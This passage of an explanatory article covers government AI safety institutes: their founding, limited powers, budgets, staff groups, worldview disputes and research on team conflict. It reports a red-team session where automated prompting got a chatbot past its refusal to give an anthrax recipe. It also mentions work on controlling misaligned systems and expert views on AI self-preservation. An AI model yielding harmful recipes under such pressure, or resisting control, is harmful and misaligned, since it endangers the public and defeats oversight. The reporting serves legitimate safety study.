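# Whether researchers with different worldviews can work together in government AI safety institutions

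## What are government AI safety institutions, and who works in them?

A government AI safety institution is a public body that employs or directs technical experts to study and test the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The first ones date from 2023. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act outside their operators' control. Private companies build most of these models, and most of the people who understand them have worked in companies or universities, so governments had to recruit outsiders to work alongside career officials and intelligence staff.

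Those colleagues often hold different worldviews. A worldview here means a person's connected beliefs about how AI will develop, which harms matter most and who should decide. A researcher who expects AI systems to escape human control within a decade may share a test budget with an official who thinks hacking and fraud are the real problem. Whether the two can do good work together depends partly on what their employer is allowed to do, what it can pay and whom it answers to.

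### Foundings and renamings

The British government was the first to act, setting up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 29 states, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration on studying the risks together. The institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 as its focus shifted towards national security.

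The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate centred on national-security risks and foreign AI. Its name changed again in the autumn of 2026. An executive order of 29 September had adopted "super intelligence" as the administration's term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and NIST's website now lists the body as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most documents about its work still use the name CAISI.

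The European AI Office, which the European Commission created within its own administration in 2024, differs in that it also enforces a law. It supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India also have institutes, and Australia has since added one. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes an agreement under which the Australian and British institutes will exchange staff.

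### Evaluations and early access

These institutions mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. *Our First Year*, an account of the UK institute by its then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes three methods. Automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length through realistic scenarios. Human uplift studies work much like randomised trials. Novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether the AI improved their chances of completing it. The institute combines the three methods because no single test can establish how dangerous a model is. It evaluated 16 models in its first year.

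A New York Times reporter watched one red-teaming session, described in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time. When testers find such problems, they tell the company, which tries to fix them and reports back.

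An evaluation does not result in a licence. Ilott and Leung write that the institute never endorses a model as safe, and that it does not publish some results because they contain sensitive material.

Testers want to find a model's faults before the public can use it, so they need the company's permission to test it before release, which is called pre-deployment access. According to slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026), CAISI had agreements with three frontier companies that gave it privileged access before and after release and let the two sides share results in confidence. The companies also waived their terms of service so that government testers could try to break a model's safeguards. In April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security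 flaws. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Powers

In Britain and the United States, all of this depends on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only legislation could change that. Two years earlier, Ilott and Leung had written that the government planned to give the institute a statutory basis. The lack of one mattered in September 2026, when, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

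CAISI is in much the same position in the United States. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary and its evaluations as unclassified. The executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June 2026 still does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A bill before Congress would write CAISI into law. By contrast, the AI Act lets the European AI Office demand information from developers, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

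Neither the British nor the American body licenses models, so a company can release one regardless of what the testers find. The testers can still persuade the company to fix a fault, or warn the rest of government. CAISI chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. The UK institute can write to the prime minister. Because both bodies depend on their reputation with companies and ministers, an internal quarrel that spoils a finding, or leaks, probably harms them more than it would harm a regulator with statutory powers.

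### Staff and money

The UK's AI Security Institute is the much larger of the two. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times report of May 2026 gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own count. The institute's figure is more reliable because the institute specifies which staff it counts. The £360 million in the same newspaper report is the government's total backing, not a yearly budget.

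CAISI's budget is usually given as $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the bill, thinks it would need closer to $100 million. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is roughly right, since the British budget of £66 million is $88 million at the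 exchange rate in the New York Times report.

NIST gives no headcount on its CAISI page. Some of the expertise comes from outside CAISI. It has research agreements with universities and with METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that test AI models, and a consortium attached to NIST had about 280 member organisations by May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports.

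Both governments pay their experts less than companies would. In its cost model, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and warns that senior researchers would have to earn more than that scale allows. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the sensible aim was to attract talented people for "tours of duty". So many of the experts in these bodies expect to stay only temporarily.

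### The four groups

Most people who work in the institutes are safety researchers, career officials, national-security staff or people from AI companies. The institutes publish their staff's professional backgrounds, but not what they believe or whom they feel they answer to, so any account of these groups' loyalties must be inferred from their careers and how their jobs work. Many individuals will not fit it.

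Safety researchers mostly trained in machine learning or a related science, and came from universities, nonprofit laboratories or company safety teams. They tend to be loyal first to their field and to the problem that drew them into it. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the British red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Safety researchers often look years ahead. Some at the UK institute study how people could keep control of AI systems that are somewhat misaligned, meaning the systems do not reliably behave as their makers intended. This work is largely meant to prepare for stronger models than today's. Safety researchers consider work good if others in the field can check the result and it still holds when models improve.

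Career officials come from policy, law, economics and public administration. Antony Declercq, for example, has a master's degree in public management and worked on digital regulation in another British department before becoming head of institutional strategy at the UK institute, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. Officials owe loyalty to whichever government is in office and to the rules of the service. Their work follows the calendar of budgets and parliamentary sessions. They have done well when a minister can act on their advice and defend it in public, and when the process behind it would survive an audit. NIST's permanent staff also bring the tradition of a measurement agency, which is to consult widely before settling on a method. CAISI did this with its guidelines for automated evaluations, which it issued as a draft and opened to public comment until 31 March 2026.

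Recruits from AI companies know from experience how developers train, test and release models. They are used to release cycles of months, and they consider a week good if the team found a serious fault and fixed it before launch. The UK institute tries to attract people who work this way and says it designed itself like a startup within government. Their loyalties are harder to judge than those of other staff. One former employee may still have friends or a financial interest in a company that the institute now tests, while another may have left the same company because of its safety record.

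National-security staff have worked in intelligence, defence or cyber operations. The UK institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. National-security staff usually hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material, given after vetting. They serve the state and its allies, and they think first about what a hostile government or a terrorist group could do with the models that exist now. They consider their work successful when a finding reaches only the people who can act on it. One of the stated goals of CAISI's national-security taskforce is to pass findings to partners inside the security community for use in their own missions.

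One person can belong to several of these groups. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the UK institute's chief technology officer, and she also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's current AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She therefore counts as both a company recruit and a government adviser with a security brief. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, likewise counts as both a safety researcher and an industry recruit. The four groups are best understood as sources of habits and obligations, several of which can influence the same person in one meeting.

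### When collaboration counts as effective

Four measures are more useful than friendliness for judging whether such people work well together, since colleagues who agree about everything can still design a bad test.

A government AI safety institution should produce sound findings, meaning that the method fits the question and the result holds up when outsiders examine it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person prompting each one), gives an example in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight at the end. Such a test will miss a serious mistake made along the way. Mixed teams ought to be better at producing sound findings, because a hacker and a statistician will look for different errors, but only if each takes the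 other's objections seriously.

Somebody must also use the findings, such as a company that repairs a safeguard or a minister who changes policy. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the UK institute warned that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. He included the institute's hedge, "though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Much other use of the findings is confidential. In the US, outsiders now see less than before because CAISI has stopped publishing its results, reportedly on instructions, as the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) complains.

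These institutions should retain skilled staff. Some turnover is normal where people join for a limited period, so the number of departures alone is weak evidence of a problem. Departures are more worrying when people leave well before they had planned to, or when those leaving all come from one group. Turnover among leaders also matters, and CAISI lost two directors in 2026, the first within days of hiring him.

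Finally, staff who think a finding is wrong, or that the body is testing for the wrong danger, should be able to say so to someone with the authority to change it without harming their careers, even if they lose the argument. This is the hardest of the four to observe, because outsiders can't easily tell whether staff have settled their disagreements or are afraid to voice them. Most of what is known comes from people who have already left. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 about CAISI's new informal reporting line to the White House, but they spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there.

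## What do the people in them disagree about?

Staff at a government AI safety institution disagree mostly about four things. They disagree about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how fast AI is advancing, and about values, such as whose harm counts and whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people in the future. Colleagues who agree on both can still disagree about what a small staff should do first. They may also disagree about professional norms, such as when to publish and how much proof a warning needs.

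Experiments can, in principle, settle disagreements about facts, but not disagreements about priorities, such as whether to study discrimination or biological weapons. A single argument often mixes several kinds of disagreement. Most of the evidence is about AI researchers in general, so applying it to government teams is an inference.

### Facts

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton are two of the best-known scientists in the field, and Christiano later joined the American institute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there are no past cases to count and no standard way to calculate the probability,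 so these figures are less precise than they look. Each one combines personal guesses about how quickly AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overblown. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

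As expected, safety researchers agreed least that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They agreed most that existing methods could produce a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

However, only 9.3% of the survey's sample were safety researchers, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. The survey is therefore better evidence of the two clusters among machine-learning researchers than of what safety researchers in government think. Progress in AI since the survey may also have changed some minds.

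Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21% of his respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry may have led them to the research. He also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, and opinions barely changed whichever text they read. A briefing for new staff would probably not close the gap either, though a longer, structured debate might do more.

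Respondents agreed more than the division into two clusters suggests. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone who holds both views could work on a test for dangerous capabilities without pretending to share a colleague's fears.

### Values

Researchers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whose harm matters most. The best-known dispute of this kind is between AI safety researchers (in the narrow sense), who study loss of control, deceptive systems and threats to humanity's survival, and AI ethics researchers, who study harm that AI already does, such as bias in automated decisions, and ask who should be held responsible for it.

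Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace the first of these communities to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great moral weight. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and its members now work throughout companies, universities and policy organisations.

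If this account is right, a recruit from that community may have learned moral convictions and factual beliefs together, which would make it harder to argue about one without seeming to attack the other. But Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth without comparing it closely with others, so they cannot show that it is unusually closed. Economists and intelligence officers also learn values and methods together.

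People may disagree even about who can be harmed. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some current or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about. He reports similar support across the professions, but the averages were 4.29 for the few safety researchers and about 3.2 to 3.3 for everyone else.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. By their keyword count, 44.6% of these were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed. They report that 83.1% of co-author ties joined two people from the same side, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two groups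 of those sizes mixed at random.

The division is real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had published on both subjects, and the calculation seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and these combine to exactly 83.1% if only ties between specialists count. So the figure describes authors who had published on only one subject, about half of those with at least two papers.

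They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. But the figure was still 86.4% when they reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general structure of the co-author network. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% with random labels, which is better evidence that the fields are separated.

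None of this measures hostility. A specialist in robot control and a specialist in fair hiring may never write together because they work on different problems. The 51% is encouraging for an institution that wants to recruit people who understand both fields.

### Priorities and the meaning of "safety"

An institution with CAISI's $10 million a year can't study every danger, so it has to prioritise. According to Roytburg and Miller, the main complaint from critics of AI safety is that attention to unlikely, extreme events takes talent and money away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. They say the main complaint from critics of AI ethics is that calls for justice or inclusion often give engineers nothing specific to build or test.

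Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued against a narrow technical agenda in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They wrote just after Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK institute. They thought only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and organisations around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. For example, a laboratory test might show that a chatbot gives sound medical advice, but not what happens when an understaffed clinic relies on it. This applies to extreme risks too, since the danger of a pathogen recipe depends partly on who can buy the materials and who is watching the suppliers.

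Others would widen the field further. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, see appeal in counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Politicians have sometimes spoken in similar terms. At the time of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked governments to address the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities, as Chen (2023) recounts in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*. Definitions also affect survey results. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey, but the later survey defined safety to include robustness and trustworthiness, which may explain part of the rise.

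The first argument for concentrating on extreme risks is that the losses could be enormous and permanent, whereas a government can correct a biased system and compensate its victims. Field quotes a 2023 statement, signed by many prominent AI scientists, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters can also argue that courts and regulators already deal with discrimination and fraud, while few public bodies can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Some also object to broadening the definition of AI safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana complained that people were using the same term for the survival of civilisation and for diversity in generated pictures.

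This case is weakest where it depends on the probability, because multiplying an enormous loss by a chance that nobody knows how to estimate can justify almost any budget. The argument about who else could do the work is stronger because it doesn't depend on such an estimate, but it assumes that the other regulators have the staff and the will to do their part.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to reconcile the two sides by showing that safety research was already broad. They selected 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from nearly 2,800 search results and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest type was errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and the smallest included the papers directly about existential risk. They concluded that presenting safety as mainly about extinction puts off researchers who work on it for other reasons and creates resistance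 among people who doubt predictions of extinction. They prefer a plural definition of safety, in which existential risk remains an important subject alongside the others.

This result is partly due to their method. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary work on statistical errors. They also left out most preprints and web forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. A director who accepts the plural definition also still has to decide what to fund first.

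In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the same two researchers compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, some of which came from the UK institute. They found that researchers in both fields worry about faulty benchmarks, opaque systems, weak governance and results that others can't reproduce, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations of an AI system's decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

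Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared problems and deliberately leave aside worldviews and funding, which may drive the conflict. They also warn against what they call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups divide the labour and never discuss how their work fits together. A government institute could easily end up this way, with one team working on cyberattacks, another on loss of control, and no occasion for either to question the other's assumptions.

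### Professional norms

People who want the same outcome may still object to each other's way of working, and much of this disagreement is about publication. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. New safety research often appears first as a preprint or a forum post. A recruit from that community may consider a finding published once it is online with its code. A NIST scientist would expect a draft and a period of public comment, and an intelligence officer might ask why anyone outside government should see it.

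People also disagree about how much evidence is needed. Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an "engineering" approach, which reasons from problems in existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which considers the extreme case of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments. Several of Field's respondents clearly preferred the engineering approach. One complained that the text Field had assigned offered "no evidence", and another said that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a trend. Someone who takes the philosophy approach might answer that direct evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to be useful.

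Part of this difference comes from how people weigh two possible mistakes. If a false alarm does harm *F*, a missed danger does harm *M*, and the danger is real with probability *p*, then warning has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F* and silence has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. A warning is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should warn when the danger is more than 50% likely, while someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times worse should warn when it is more than 10% likely. These two people can interpret the same data in the same way and still give opposite advice, so their apparent disagreement about scientific standards is partly a disagreement about values.

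### One test result, four readings

In an invented example, an institute tests whether a new model helps novices carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure. Two hundred novices have ordinary internet access, and another 200 have the model as well. Ten people in the first group (5%) and 16 in the second (8%) succeed.

The success rate has risen by three percentage points, or 60% of its original value. But the groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about eight. The institute would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise.

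The table shows how a member of each staff group might react, judging by the habits of their profession.

| Staff group | Likely conclusion | What they want done | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Possibly an early sign, since the next model may help much more | Warn developers now, repeat the test on each new model and publish the method | Facts (speed of progress) and norms (proof) |
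| Career officials | Too uncertain for a minister to defend in public | Get an outside review and a larger trial before any warning | Norms (proof) |
| Recruits from AI companies | A fault that the developer can probably reduce before launch | Send the developer the conversations that helped, then retest within days | Priorities (repair before further measurement) |
| National-security staff | Even a small gain matters if a capable group is already trying | Restrict the result and ask the intelligence agencies who might use it | Facts (who is trying) and norms (secrecy) |

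Differences in values start to matter once the four discuss a remedy. If the developer blocks the model's answers on the subject, students and biologists with legitimate questions lose some help, and staff may disagree about how much of that loss a small reduction in danger justifies. Someone may also ask whether a trial with more than 2,000 participants is the best use of the money when criminals are already using AI to defraud people. That objection may rest on a different view of whose harm is most urgent.

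The larger trial would help resolve only some of these disagreements. A clear rise of three points would give the official a result to defend, and a clear null result would weaken the case for a warning about this model. But the safety researcher still wouldn't know how much the next model will help, and the security officer still wouldn't know who is trying to carry out the procedure. The argument over publication might get worse, because a firm result about which kinds of help work would also be more useful to an attacker.

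## What does research on mixed teams predict?

Psychologists and management researchers have studied mixed teams for decades, mostly in companies and classrooms. They have found that a wider range of knowledge can improve a team's work, but that teams reporting more conflict tend to perform worse. Both results vary so much between settings that the director of an AI institute can't use the averages to predict how a team will do. The conditions behind the variation are more useful to know, because a director can influence some of them.

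### How difference helps and how it harms

Some early studies of diverse groups found that diversity improved performance, while others found that it harmed performance. Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan tried to explain these conflicting results in *Work group diversity and group performance* (2004). Their "categorization-elaboration model" describes two processes that can occur in the same team.

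In the helpful process, team members who know different things share what they know, consider what their colleagues have shared, and combine it into a decision. The model's term for this is elaboration. It matters most when a task is too complex for one person, and it happens only if the members are able and willing to do it.

In the earlier example of novices attempting a hazardous laboratory procedure, a biologist might notice that most of them failed at a step a commercial supplier would do for a fee, so the test understates the danger. An engineer who used to work for the developer might know that the company is about to replace the safeguard being tested. They can correct the test by combining what they know, which neither could have done alone.

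The harmful process starts when people sort their colleagues into "us" and "them". They do so most readily when a difference is easy to notice and seems to explain how someone behaves. Colleagues see the engineer as "the company person" and hear her remark about the safeguard as an excuse for her former employer. Sorting does not always lead to bias, but it is more likely to when one group feels that another threatens its standing. Biased colleagues share less information and discount what they hear, so the team gets little benefit from its variety.

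Van Knippenberg and colleagues also advise against dividing differences into good and bad kinds, since any difference can bring a team useful knowledge, lead its members to sort each other into groups, or both. For example, someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may know the safety literature unusually well, and colleagues may also see that person as a member of a camp.

The model is hard to test because it allows for both good and bad outcomes. To test it, researchers have to measure not only a team's diversity and performance, but also whether its members shared and examined information and whether they were biased against each other.

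### Differences of information and differences of values

In a 1999 study of 92 work groups at a relocation company, Jehn, Northcraft and Neale tried to find out which differences matter (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1999). They surveyed employees about their backgrounds and goals, then compared the answers with performance data and with supervisors' assessments of matters such as on-time delivery.

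Neale later wrote in Scientific American that groups mixed in age and sex had better morale. Groups whose members differed in education and jobs had more task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work. Differences in goals and values led to task conflict and also to relationship conflict, meaning personal friction and distrust. According to the Stanford account, these differences are potentially the most damaging kind of diversity.

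It also treats goals and values together, and adds that problems become easier to handle once a team accepts a goal, because members know they share it. People with different moral beliefs may therefore still be able to work together if they accept the same assignment. A safety researcher worried about future systems and an intelligence officer worried about terrorists may both want to know whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. They would have a more serious problem if one thought the institute existed to warn the public and the other to supply the intelligence agencies.

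The study covered only one relocation company, so it is weak evidence for any of this. It also gives little support to the idea that teams should argue more. De Dreu and Weingart's later review, *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003), combined the study with an earlier one by Jehn and listed a correlation of −0.31 between task conflict and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Groups that disagreed more about their work tended to do it less well, so if varied knowledge helped these groups, arguing more was probably not the reason.

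### Task conflict and relationship conflict

By the late 1990s, management textbooks taught that task conflict was mostly useful and relationship conflict mostly harmful. De Dreu and Weingart tested this with a meta-analysis, averaging the results of 30 studies. Both kinds of conflict had almost the same negative correlation with performance. They excluded one study as an outlier because it found a correlation of +0.44 for task conflict, but including it would have changed the average for task conflict only from −0.23 to −0.20.

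*The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) reports a larger analysis that De Wit, Greer and Jehn published in 2012. It covered 116 studies and 8,880 groups, and the correlation for task conflict was close to zero. The analysis also covered process conflict, which is disagreement about who should do what and how. The most thorough recent analysis is *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun. They searched for studies up to January 2023, found 268 separate samples, and added status conflict, a struggle over rank within the team.

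The table gives the average correlation with team performance, corrected for measurement error, and the number of samples behind it.

| Kind of conflict | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.23 (25) | −0.01 (95) | −0.09 (211) |
| Relationship | −0.22 (24) | −0.16 (80) | −0.28 (204) |
| Process | not measured | −0.15 (24) | −0.33 (40) |
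| Status | not measured | not measured | −0.38 (15) |

A correlation of −0.09 is very weak. Differences in task conflict account for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings. If these correlations are normally distributed, teams with more task conflict do better in about 38% of settings. The figure is about 14% for relationship conflict and about 7% for process conflict.

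The latest figures look worse than those of 2012 partly because the two analyses corrected for measurement error differently. With a correction closer to the older one, the average for relationship conflict weakens to −0.23, according to the newer analysis's *Online Appendix*. The difference in correction accounts for about two-fifths of the change in that average since 2012. With the same adjustment, the average for task conflict is still negative, at −0.07.

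All three analyses found that task conflict does most harm when it occurs together with relationship conflict. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were weakly correlated, and −0.35 where they were strongly correlated. The later analyses are not independent of the earlier ones because they include many of the same studies, but the pattern held when they added a great deal of new data. De Dreu and Weingart also cite research by Simons and Peterson in which task conflict was less likely to occur with relationship conflict when team members trusted each other.

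De Dreu and Weingart class disputes about facts and the distribution of resources as task conflict, and disputes about values and political preferences as relationship conflict. Such values are largely a private matter in a relocation company, but staff at an AI institute have to discuss them at work because someone must decide whose harm to test for. Task and relationship conflict may therefore be unusually hard to separate at an AI institute, although nobody has measured this.

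Later evidence has not confirmed the hopeful idea that senior experts can argue safely. De Wit and colleagues seemed to support it when they found a slightly positive correlation of 0.09 for task conflict in top management teams, compared with −0.21 for teams lower down, but Yuan and colleagues, with more studies, found no clear difference. Findings on types of work also conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict did the least harm in production teams, de Wit and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of task, and Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service teams.

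Conflict may drive staff away from an institute even if its reports remain good. De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict correlated at −0.45 with trust and −0.31 with commitment to the group, far more strongly than with performance. For process conflict, the figures were −0.59 and −0.54. Losing staff would be a serious problem for an institute that competes with AI companies for the same people.

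### Cause and effect

Nearly all of these figures come from surveys in which team members report how much conflict they have. De Dreu and Weingart warn that poor performance may cause conflict rather than the reverse, since people on a failing team have more to argue about and may blame each other. Yuan and colleagues found some signs that this distorts the figures. The negative correlation between task conflict and performance was stronger when teams rated their own performance than when someone else did, and stronger when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time.

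Results were also more favourable when survey questions asked about debates and differences of opinion than when they used more general words such as "conflict". Members of a team that gets on badly may be quicker to call a discussion a conflict, in which case the survey partly measures their mood.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and in several that De Dreu and Weingart describe, disagreement helped. Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey found that groups made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion. Other researchers found that people made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option.

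Carnevale and Probst, by contrast, found that people thought much less flexibly when they expected a hostile negotiation, although those who expected a cooperative one thought more flexibly than people who expected no conflict at all. The experiments and the surveys are compatible if different opinions help a team while a hostile atmosphere harms it. If so, an institute might do best to hire people who disagree and give them a procedure for disagreeing, such as adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together.

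### Politically mixed Wikipedia editors

Unlike most studies of conflict, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Evans and colleagues, 2017) examines people whose political outlooks clash. It uses millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. It estimates each editor's politics from how much they had contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, then compares the quality of articles written by different mixtures of editors.

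Wikipedia articles by a balanced mix of politically opposed editors were better than those by editors with similar views. The difference was largest for political articles, but it also appeared for social issues and even for science. On the talk pages, where editors discuss changes, the mixed teams had longer debates than moderates did. Their debates were more competitive but also more constructive and more focused on the substance. The mixed teams also made more use of Wikipedia's policies, such as those on what counts as a reliable source.

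*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats polarization among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength. It gives the same explanation, that long arguments force editors to take several points of view into account in an article. This fits the categorization-elaboration model, since the editors had different information and a reason to examine it.

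This is the most encouraging evidence on worldviews, because it shows that people with opposed beliefs can produce better work together, including on the subjects that divide them. But the editors were volunteers who chose their articles and could leave at any time. People who disliked the arguments may have left early, so the successful teams may consist largely of people who enjoy debate. Articles that were already good might also have attracted a wider range of editors.

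An AI institute can copy the policies more easily than the other conditions. It can agree in advance on what counts as evidence and how a report should describe uncertainty, and staff can then appeal to those rules during an argument. But it can't let a debate continue for months when a company plans to release a model next week, and an official who loses the argument can't move on to another article.

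### Faultlines

How a team's differences overlap may matter as much as how many there are. A team has a faultline when several differences divide its members into the same subgroups. For example, if the members who come from AI companies are also the ones who expect a catastrophe, a dispute about AI companies or about catastrophe sets the same people against each other. Researchers expect faultlines to make teams more likely to split into camps.

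A common way to measure the strength of a faultline is to ask how much of the total variation in a team lies between its subgroups. For any division of the team into two subgroups, the strength is

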